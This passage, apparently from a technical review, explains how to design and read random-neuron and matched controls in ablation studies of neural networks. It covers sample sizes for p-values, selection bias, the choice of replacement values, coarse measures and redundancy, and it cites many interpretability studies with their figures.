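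With five random seeds, the number Issam and colleagues used, the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, however large the gap between the selected neurons and the random ones. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random sets, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Testing several sets of neurons requires more random sets, because some of the tested sets will look unusual by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 16 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of about 0.003 or lower, which takes at least 319 random sets.

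To save computation, researchers often report how many standard deviations the chosen set lies above the random mean. Turning that number into a probability requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is normal, 2.3% of random sets would lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, but without any assumption about shape, the share could be as high as 20%. Ablation effects often have a long upper tail, as in Qin and colleagues' perplexity results, so the normal figure can be far too small.

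### Neurons for Python constructs

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested enough random sets of neurons to show how much these details matter. Wilam searched OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 hidden MLP neurons, for neurons that respond to particular Python constructs, such as `for` loops.

For each construct, Wilam generated prompts where the construct's word plays its normal role and others where the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt, divided by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code. The 5% of neurons with the largest scores, 7,373 in all, are the construct's "carriers".

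Zeroing the carriers should make the model worse at predicting tokens that the construct's grammar fixes, such as the colon Python requires after `try`. The prompts for 16 constructs contained such tokens. At those positions, Wilam compared the rise in loss after zeroing the carriers with the average rise over 200 random sets of neurons of the same size.

| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss over random (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random mean |
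|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

A nat is the unit of loss computed with the natural logarithm. An extra 0.40 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about a third lower. For `try`, the extra loss was 5.95 nats, enough to reduce a typical probability of 0.92 to about 0.002.

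The results for single constructs are weaker. At the end of training, the carriers of only eight of the 16 constructs did more harm than all 320 random sets. The carriers of six others did more harm than the random average, but not more than every random set. With 320 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or 0.0031, which is just low enough to be significant after correction for 16 tests. With 200 sets, no construct could have reached significance.

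The random sets' spread also kept growing as Wilam drew more of them, because a few sets happened to include neurons on which the model depends heavily. For example, each set contains 5% of the neurons, so two given neurons end up in the same set about once in 400 draws. If losing both does great damage, 20 sets will miss it 95% of the time, while 320 sets will include it at least once about 55% of the time. The standard deviation estimated from 20 sets would usually be much too small.

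Wilam therefore reports the difference from the random mean in nats instead of standard deviations, and bases the main conclusion on how many constructs exceed that mean. The mean is a cautious threshold, because a few very harmful random sets pull it above the typical random result. But a test that counts constructs treats them as independent, and they may not be. The `for` loop's carriers, at least, tend to carry many other constructs too, so a few generally important neurons could raise several of the 16 results together.

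Ablating carriers may do more harm than ablating an equal number of random neurons because carriers are more active. Wilam's comparison of two scoring methods suggests that activation size matters. The main method measures a neuron's usual spread separately for 20 kinds of position in the code. A cruder version uses one spread for all positions, so it also picks neurons whose activations are large only because of where they are read. At the end of training, ablating the cruder method's carriers did more harm, with a median of 0.73 nats above random compared with 0.40 for the main method's. Wilam's explanation is that "ablation rewards size". A less precise selection can therefore produce a larger gap over uniformly random neurons. A control matched by activation size would show how much of the 0.40 nats remains.

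### Selecting from noise

Random sets provide a fair comparison only if the researcher didn't use the same measurements both to choose the tested neurons and to compare them with the random sets. Suppose all neurons in a network are equally important and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. On average, the highest of a million scores will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 90 will be about 4.0 above it.

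On new text, those 90 neurons would do no better than average, because their high scores came from noise in the original measurements. Real scores combine noise with true differences, so the advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. If noise accounts for half of the variance, and the noise and true differences are both normally distributed, a high-scoring neuron keeps about half of its advantage on average when researchers measure it again. To avoid this bias, researchers can rank neurons on one part of the data and test them on another.

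Selecting neurons by one quantity and testing them by another also helps. Wilam ranked neurons by their activations and measured how removing them changed the loss, so noise in the loss couldn't have influenced which neurons were selected.

If the search involved many choices, researchers can repeat it on shuffled data. Bektursun did this in *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) for attention heads in the language model Gemma 4 31B. An attention head is one of the parallel units within an attention block. It is larger than a neuron, but the same statistics apply. Bektursun scored 192 heads by how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences, a sign that they copy text. Four heads that mattered most in tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits, were all among the 38 with the highest copying scores.

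The probability that four heads would all fall in the top 38 by chance is 0.0013. Bektursun then shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, each time keeping the best result over several kinds of score and cutoff, which raised the probability to 0.013. The four heads were also among five that had ranked first or second in some task. Including the fifth, which had a low copying score, gives a probability of 0.006 before adjusting for the choice of score and cutoff. The link is still unlikely to be chance, but much of its apparent strength depended on the choice of heads, scores and cutoffs.

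### One attention head and its neighbours

Bektursun then tested one of the four heads, L26.28, against a control from the same layer. For this test, Gemma's layer 26 was part of a system that used a simulated robot to move cubes. The layer kept its weights from training on text, and only the networks around it were trained on the task.

Across 30 attempts, the system succeeded 63.3% of the time with all heads intact, 10.0% with head L26.28 zeroed and 46.7% with the control head zeroed. Zeroing L26.28 therefore reduced the success rate 3.2 times as much as zeroing the control. Both heads are in the same layer, so the difference can't be explained by one layer being more fragile than another. But the control head had a low copying score and wasn't chosen at random, so the comparison resembles removing neurons from the bottom of a ranking.

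A ratio of two drops is unstable when the smaller drop comes from only a few attempts. Zeroing the control head turned five successes into failures. If it had turned eight, the ratio would have been 2.0, and if it had turned three, 5.3. Across five separately trained systems, the average ratio was 1.82 (p = 0.039).

Layer 26 has only 32 heads, so Bektursun could zero each one in turn instead of drawing a random sample. This gives a complete null distribution matched by layer. Head L26.28 ranked fourth, which corresponds to a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125. Its effect is large but not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The lowest possible p-value, for the top-ranked head, was 1/32, or about 0.031.

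L26.28 still ranked fourth in its layer after Bektursun adjusted statistically for the size of each head's output weights, so those weights don't explain its rank. The adjustment was needed because a head with larger output weights writes more into the residual stream, and zeroing it therefore makes a larger change. Within the layer, zeroing heads with higher copying scores tended to cause less damage, the opposite of what we would expect if copying made a head important.

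### Features matched by activation size

Some of the most extensive matching by activation size comes from work on features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction, or feature, is scaled by a strength that changes from token to token, much as a neuron's activation scales its output vector. Researchers remove a feature by subtracting its current contribution from the residual stream.

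In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. For comparison, they removed random features from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

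In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did. Cho and colleagues also divided the features of Gemma-2-2B into four groups by activation size. The difference appeared even in the group with the smallest activations, so activation size alone doesn't explain it.

Many of these effects are tiny, however. With one family of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the median change in logit was −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the word by about 0.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.37, which lowers the odds by about 31%. With enough comparisons, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so the count of 178 layers is weak evidence of how much the model relies on these features.

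The controls may also have been too weak a comparison. Removing them had almost no effect, with median changes between 0 and −0.0012. Cho and colleagues measured each control at the positions where the single-token feature was active, but matching average activation size doesn't guarantee that the control was active there too. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

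The controls also differed from the single-token features in direction. The single-token features in this test point in roughly the same direction as the model's vector for their word, so removing them might lower that word's logit simply because of this alignment. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for controls that matched it to within 0.02 in cosine. In Gemma-2-2B, the typical single-token feature had at most two such controls among some 16,000 features. In the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they examined, it had none. Features aligned that closely with a word are nearly always single-token features, so hardly any are left to serve as controls.

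They then used the five best-aligned features available for each comparison as controls. In Llama, these were still much less aligned than the single-token features, with a typical cosine gap of 0.51. Removing the single-token features did significantly more harm than removing the controls in eight of nine layers across the two models. But in layer 1 of Llama, removing a single-token feature changed the logit by −1.91 on average, compared with −1.32 for a control, which is 69% as much. In the other three Llama layers, the controls had 35% to 54% of the effect. Alignment therefore seems to explain a good part of the harm in Llama, and closer matches, if they existed, might explain more.

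### Matching the size of the total change

Matching features or neurons one by one doesn't equalise the total change from removing a whole set, because the total also depends on how much their contributions reinforce or cancel each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that addresses this problem.

One experiment tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, draws on the same internal features as its direct answer. Each model answered a question once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the answer each time, then removed the shared ones from the direct run. As a control, they removed features active only in the direct run, adding them to the removal set in random order until the total change vector was about as long as the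 one from removing the shared features.

The table gives the average drop in the probability of the model's answer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Shared features | Random, same number | Random, same total length | Largest features, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.494 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
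| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.935 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the random controls as close to zero. This description fits the Gemma models but not Llama, where the length-matched control had nearly half the effect of the shared features. Shared and random features also differed little in a separate test on Llama. When the researchers set all the activations to zero and restored only the shared features, the model's probability for its answer recovered to 108% of the original. Restoring the same number of random features brought it back to 92%. The contrast was far clearer in Qwen3-8B, where the figures were 105% and 8%.

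Removing the most active features, whether shared or not, had almost exactly the same effect as removing the shared ones (last column of the table). The two sets may largely overlap. If so, the experiment can't show whether being shared matters beyond being highly active.

The length-matched control would answer this if the matches were good, but it probably has few features to choose from. For Llama on another test, LogiQA, the shared features made up about 61% of all features active in either run. If each run activates about the same number of features, each has about three shared features for every unique one. The unique features may be too few to produce a change of the required length, especially if they are also less active. In that case, part of the gap could still come from the size of the removal.

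### The same place with different content

A random-neuron baseline applies the intervention to other neurons. Another control keeps the location and size of the change but scrambles its content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied this control to whole blocks of an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence recurrently.

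They first replaced a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ over 256 images, which adds the change $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the entries of $\Delta$ among the stream's dimensions before adding it. With $\Pi$ for the shuffle, the two changes have the same length at every token:

$$\lVert \Pi\Delta\rVert = \lVert\Delta\rVert$$

If the original and shuffled changes do equal harm, the harm comes from the size and location of the disturbance, not from losing what the block computed. Kousar and Zia call the difference in harm the content effect. They measured it on 50,000 images, averaging over ten shuffles per block, in the smallest MambaVision model and two attention-only classifiers.

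| Model (12 blocks each) | Mean loss of accuracy (points) | Largest content effect (points) | Blocks where the original change was worse | Blocks where the shuffled change was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 6 | 2 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 5 | 2 |

In MambaVision-T, the largest drop in accuracy from removing a block was 1.13 points. A standard analysis would call that block the most important, but the shuffled change at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. The block's top rank therefore doesn't show that what it computes is especially important.

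A difference too small to be significant doesn't prove that two effects are equal, so Kousar and Zia also tested for equivalence. Before the full runs, they decided to treat an average content effect within 0.10 points of zero as negligible. For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval ran from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside that range.

The method does detect content effects in the attention-only models, but these models also lose more accuracy per block, which leaves more room for a difference. Dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage to allow for this gives 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this ratio, MambaVision-T is much like Swin-T, and it differs mainly in how little it loses without any one block. The finding also depends on the measure, since in nearly every block of MambaVision-T the original and shuffled changes affected the probability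 of the correct class slightly differently.

A shuffled control can be too harsh, because shuffling can move large values into dimensions where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, replacing the output with its average lowered performance by 1.4 points, while the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a milder control in MambaVision-T that left each value in place and flipped the signs of about half of them. They again found almost no average content effect.

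Using only one shuffle was sometimes misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. Three blocks of the largest MambaVision model looked significant after one shuffle, but none did after ten.

When several blocks are tested together, the shuffles also have to preserve the alignment between the blocks' changes. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 20.58 points. Shuffling each block's change separately lowered it by only 4.22 points, but this also destroyed any alignment between the changes. Using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserved their alignment, and the drop grew to 7.81 points. Much of the harm from removing these blocks together therefore depends on the content of their changes, although removing the blocks one at a time hardly showed this.

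The same control would work for neurons. Researchers could measure how removing a set of neurons changes an MLP block's output, then shuffle the entries of that change and add it to the output while leaving the neurons active. Comparing the original change with the shuffled one would separate the loss of what the neurons contribute from the effect of any change of that size in the block's output.

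### Matching by damage

A matched-damage control tests whether removing a set of neurons harms one ability in particular, which the previous controls do not show. Researchers remove larger and larger random sets until a general measure, such as perplexity on ordinary text, is as bad as it is when the chosen set is removed. They then compare the two damaged models on the target ability.

Suppose removing 100 chosen neurons doubles perplexity and lowers a grammar score by 30 points, while removing 100 random neurons does almost nothing. If removing 20,000 random neurons also doubles perplexity and lowers the grammar score by 28 points, general damage can explain nearly all of the grammar loss. If removing the 20,000 doubles perplexity but lowers the score by only 5 points, the chosen neurons are more closely connected to grammar than the random ones. In both cases, removing the chosen neurons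 does far more harm per neuron, but that doesn't show whether the harm is specific to grammar.

The general measure used for matching should not depend heavily on the target ability. Perplexity partly reflects grammar, so matching by perplexity makes a set of grammar neurons look less specific than it is. Perplexity can also miss serious damage. Removing keystone neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B raised perplexity hardly more than removing random ones, but the model failed all four benchmarks. Matching by perplexity alone would therefore make the keystone neurons look specific to whichever benchmark was the target.

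## Experiments that change how a neuron is disturbed and how damage is measured

Most ablation experiments set neurons to zero and count wrong answers. Both choices affect the comparison with random neurons. A neuron that looks vital when set to zero can look irrelevant when set to another value, and a score as coarse as an error count can miss the harm done by removing a neuron.

### What to put in a neuron's place

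A running network needs some number at every position, so researchers can't remove a neuron without putting a value in its place.

| Operation | New value of the neuron | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Whether the network needs the neuron's output at all |
| Mean | Its average over many texts | Whether the output has to vary with the text |
| Resampling | Its value on an unrelated text | Whether the value has to belong to the current text |
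| Counterfactual | Its value on a text that differs in one relevant detail | Whether the neuron carries that detail |
| Peak | Its most common value | Whether it has to depart from its resting level |
| Optimal constant | The constant that does the least harm | How well the network could do without the neuron's information |
| Added noise | Its own value plus a random number | How precise the value has to be |
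| Rescaling | Its own value times a factor | Whether more or less of the output changes behavior |
| Shifting | Its own value moved toward the average for another class | Whether the neuron can turn one answer into another |

Replacing a neuron's activation with a zero, mean, peak, optimal constant or resampled value removes all of its information about the current text. The other four operations leave some of that information in place, so a small effect from one of them doesn't show that the network doesn't need the neuron.

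Suppose a neuron's activation $m$ stays near 5 on every text, and a later neuron computes

$$y = \max(0,\; m + s - 5)$$

where $s$ is a signal between 0 and 1 that the network needs. With $m = 5$, $y$ equals $s$ and the signal gets through. Replacing $m$ with its mean, 5, changes nothing. Replacing it with 0 makes $m + s - 5$ negative for every $s$, so $y$ is always 0 and the signal is lost. Zeroing makes the neuron look essential, while mean replacement makes it look irrelevant.

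Both results are correct. The network depends on the constant 5, but the neuron carries no information about the text. An engineer could replace it with the constant vector $5v_k$, added to the block's output, so the harm from zeroing such a neuron isn't evidence that it stores knowledge. The mean isn't always a neutral value either. A neuron that is 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value that later layers never received from it in training.

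Language models contain real examples of the near-constant neuron, although these are entries in the residual stream rather than hidden neurons. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), setting a model's few enormous activations to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity on Wikipedia text infinite and reduced average accuracy on a set of benchmarks to 36.75%. Fixing the same activations at their means gave a perplexity of 5.47 and an accuracy of 68.94%, a negligible change from the intact model according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm, so a comparison based on zeroing alone would have shown a large gap without revealing that constants could replace the massive activations. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed even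 when Ji and colleagues fixed its keystone neurons at their averages.

### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement value can do harm. The value deletes information about the current input, and it may also mislead later layers by resembling a different input or one that the network has never encountered, which the paper calls spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two equally likely inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the information is deleted and the classifier gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's value is replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0, and its loss is infinite.

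To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm. With $M(x)$ for the model's original prediction on input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ for its prediction when the component has the value $a$, they minimise the average divergence between the two:

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M_a(x)\big)\big], \qquad a^{*} = \arg\min_a \Delta(a)$$

No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the optimal constant $a^{*}$. If $a$ is drawn at random, independently of $x$, the expected harm is an average of $\Delta(a)$ over the draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Any harm beyond $\Delta(a^{*})$ must therefore come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other values do.

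Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. As a reference, they used counterfactual values from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Mean harm per component (KL) | Rank correlation with counterfactual harm |
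|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, replacement with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacement with zero, so at least 89% of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing rather than lost information. The correlations show that the replacement value also changes which components rank as important. The ranking from zeroing agreed least with the counterfactual reference.

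Finding optimal constants requires extra training, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the search may find a value that makes the model use a route it didn't use before. Some components may have no neutral value. Researchers comparing chosen neurons with random ones would also have to optimise the constants for every random set, since otherwise the chosen neurons would get a gentler intervention than the controls.

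### Replacement values under random removal

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared different replacement values for randomly chosen neurons. They define neurons as the numbers that attention heads produce before the block's output matrix mixes them. To find a neuron's peak, they sorted its activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. The table gives percentage accuracy after they replaced a random half of these neurons, averaged over three random seeds. Mistral 7B predicts the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden words, and ViT classifies images.

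| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Values from random input | 17.93 to 27.01 | 16.10 to 24.83 | 39.29 |

Replacing neurons' values with peaks, means or zeros gave results within four points of each other, but using values from random input did much more harm. In Mistral, replacing a random half of the neurons caused a loss of about 9 points with peaks and up to 42 with values from random input. The harm from random removal therefore depends on how the neurons are removed as well as on the network.

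Peaks, means and zeros are similar because most of these neurons vary roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority are centred elsewhere, so zero is an unusual value for them. A random set contains few of these neurons, but a ranking by activation size would favour them. Zeroing can therefore widen the gap between top-ranked and random neurons even if the top-ranked ones carry no more information.

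Some findings persist when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their role in mathematics. Performance on grade-school math problems fell by 40.6% with the heads zeroed and by 36.3% with them fixed at their means, while general performance fell by 1.0% in both cases. Zeroing five random heads lowered performance on the same math problems by 6.0%. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each of several domains. Removing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than removing another domain's neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a counterfactual value.

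Tests of sufficiency appear to be more sensitive to the choice of replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), when researchers removed the circuits, zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When they kept only the circuit and replaced everything else, the original prediction was preserved in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A sufficiency test replaces most of the network, so misleading effects of the replacement values can distort the result in far more places. A random-circuit baseline would need the same replacement rule to be comparable.

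### Shifting neurons instead of removing them

Zeroing can also miss neurons that the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied the 768 numbers that each layer of M-BERT, a multilingual model, passes to the next. They ranked these units by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. One ranking, called Probeless, compares each unit's average activation for different values of an attribute, such as masculine and feminine words for gender.

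About 400 units in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without changing the model's error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or meaningless punctuation. Zeroing from the bottom of a ranking sometimes worked better than zeroing from the top, and overall the rankings hardly differed. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the rankings were worthless or that the model didn't use these units for grammar.

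Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the units toward another class instead. To turn a word with attribute value $z$ into one with value $z'$, they changed each selected unit $k$ by

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big)$$

where $q_k(z)$ is the unit's average activation on words with value $z$. The factor $\alpha_k$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the last. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless units gave an error rate of 49%, while zeroing the same 50 gave 1%. In 37% of all predictions, the shifted model produced the right word in the wrong form. Zeroing produced no errors of that kind.

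These results explain why zeroing failed to separate the rankings. Zeroing units doesn't set them to their values for the opposite gender, and the other 718 units may still have carried enough information about the original gender. Antverg and Belinkov also left the words visible to the model, so it only had to reproduce a word it had just read. This task is easy enough that the model can be damaged considerably before its answer changes.

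The shift clearly separated the rankings, but partly because of how it was designed. Shifting units from random rankings raised the error rate only a little, and shifting bottom-ranked units had no effect. But the size of each shift depends on the difference between class averages, which Probeless also uses to rank units, so its bottom-ranked units barely move. The random comparison therefore doesn't control for the size of the disturbance. The type of error is better evidence, because about three-quarters of the errors kept the word and changed only its form, which a large but arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to do.

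The method used to read information out of neurons can also distort a comparison. Antverg and Belinkov trained two kinds of classifier on top-ranked, bottom-ranked and randomly chosen neurons, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In about half of the combinations, at least at some set sizes, one classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked ones, so the quality of the classifier mattered more than the quality of the ranking.

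### Small changes to large weights

Adding to a value and multiplying it can lead to very different conclusions about importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use "neuron" to mean the weight of a single connection in a network. They sorted all the weights of an image classifier by absolute size, divided them into ten equal bands and disturbed one band at a time. As a baseline, they applied the same operation to a random 10% of the weights and averaged the results over ten draws. The table shows how much accuracy ResNet-18, a common image classifier, lost on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

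| Operation | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

The paper describes these losses as percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the original accuracy. That accuracy was around 80%, so losing 79 points would leave the network far below the 10% it could get by guessing among ten classes.

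Disturbing the largest weights did five to seven times as much damage as the random baseline with addition and subtraction, and 15 to 24 times as much with multiplication and division. The researchers point out that part of the larger gap comes from the size of the change, because multiplying a large weight changes it by more than multiplying a small one. For example, disturbing the second band appears more than twice as harmful as disturbing random weights with addition, but no different with multiplication.

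The experiment also compared each weight's size with the effect of zeroing that weight alone. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose removal hurt accuracy most, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This suggests that size is a weak guide to importance, but some of the disagreement may come from unreliable measurement, because deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise.

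Chen, Yin and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to do without the weights. They zeroed a band, kept it at zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two larger networks stayed near chance after losing the largest 10%, but recovered after losing any other band. By dividing the top band more finely, they traced the lasting damage to around the largest 0.1%. Whether a network can replace a weight through retraining is a separate question from whether it needs that weight now.

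### One name for two interventions

A programming error can make an experiment remove something other than what its author intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing existing code for zeroing attention heads, and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each attention block has 12 heads. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ for its part of the output matrix, the block adds

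$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

to the residual stream. Zeroing head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero, which removes one term of the sum. The faulty code instead zeroed a twelfth of the entries of $o$. By that point the output matrix has mixed the heads, so each entry contains contributions from all 12.

Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads both ways on a copying task, in which the model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap. A random baseline wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the faulty code would have applied the same wrong operation to the random heads.

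### Scores that cannot fall, or hardly do

Huang also compared two measures of harm. Accuracy is how often the correct token is the model's first choice. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, and it changes even when the first choice doesn't.

GPT-2 small got none of 200 simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there, which is called a floor effect. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, although its average log-probability was −0.83 nats, a typical probability of only about 0.44. Zeroing one of the five most important heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce that probability to about 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 can easily remain the model's first choice, so accuracy may fall little or not at all.

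The floor can also make an intervention look specific to one task. Accuracy would have shown no loss on addition, so any loss on copying would have made the five heads seem to serve copying alone. But zeroing them also lowered log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying.

Log-probability doesn't fully solve the problem. The model gave the correct sums a typical probability of about 0.0006, so it couldn't add even before the ablation. A further fall in that probability shows that the model's guesses changed, but is weak evidence about its arithmetic. A fair test of specificity needs a second task that the model can do, though not perfectly.

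### What the matched controls showed

Huang chose the five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets drawn from the other heads in the same layers as the chosen five.

| | Mean loss of log-probability (nats) | 5th to 95th percentile of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
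| Random heads, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets caused as much harm as the chosen heads (p = 0.001 for each comparison), so fragile layers can't explain the harm.

The small p-values are less impressive than they look, however, because Huang ranked the heads by the harm from zeroing them and then tested them on the same kind of harm. The order of the heads was almost identical in the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five were nearly certain to beat random heads again. The test mainly confirms that heads differ reliably. The effect sizes, 0.412 against 0.029 and 0.051, show how much they differ. These are averages over heads zeroed one at a time. Huang never zeroed the five together, so the results don't show what that would do.

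The evidence that the heads are specific to copying didn't hold up. Disturbing them harmed copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples, this difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), though disturbing the heads still clearly harmed copying more than either control did. The effect was much stronger in DistilGPT2, at 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), but that model's accuracy on addition was also zero.

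### When a flat baseline comes from the measure

A random baseline is flat when removing random neurons leaves the score unchanged, which can happen even if the model loses confidence. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the right answer over its only rival average 4 nats, with a standard deviation of 1 across questions. Removing random neurons lowers the log-odds by 0.5 on every question, and removing the chosen ones lowers them by 4, an effect eight times as large. But accuracy falls by about 0.02 points after random removal and by 50 points after chosen removal, a ratio of roughly 2,500. Accuracy exaggerates the difference because it changes only when a question's log-odds fall below zero, and random removal pushes very few questions past that threshold.

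A flat baseline is suspect if the undamaged model already scores near the floor or the ceiling, or if the test has so few questions that one changed answer shifts the score by more than the expected effect. It is also uninformative if the operation hardly disturbs the random neurons, as when researchers replace steady activations with their means. To check whether a score responds to damage, researchers can enlarge the random sets until the score falls. They can also repeat the comparison with a continuous measure, such as log-probability on the same questions.

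Ji and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both checks. Removing 1% of the neurons at random lowered the MMLU score substantially, so MMLU is sensitive to random damage. Removing 90 random neurons raised the loss on web text by about 0.004 nats per token (converted from perplexity), while removing the 90 keystone neurons raised it by about 3.8, some 900 times as much. The flat baseline in that model therefore isn't an artefact of counting right answers. A continuous measure taken on a different task can still miss damage, as perplexity did in Qwen3-8B.

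## Experiments on redundancy and on combinations of neurons

Removing neurons one at a time can hide the importance of neurons that back each other up. Larger parts of a network show a similar effect. In the MambaVision image classifiers, Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. For two neighbouring blocks, most of the excess remained when they replaced the original changes with shuffled ones that had the same alignment. So part of such an excess can come from disturbances adding up rather than from the loss of backups.

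### Every subset of four neurons

Qin and colleagues removed each of the 15 possible subsets of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and measured perplexity each time. The undamaged model's perplexity was 17.92. The table also gives the rise in log perplexity, which is the rise in average loss per token, in nats. The last column gives the sum of the rises from removing the same neurons one at a time.

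| Neurons removed | Perplexity | Rise in log perplexity | Sum of separate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
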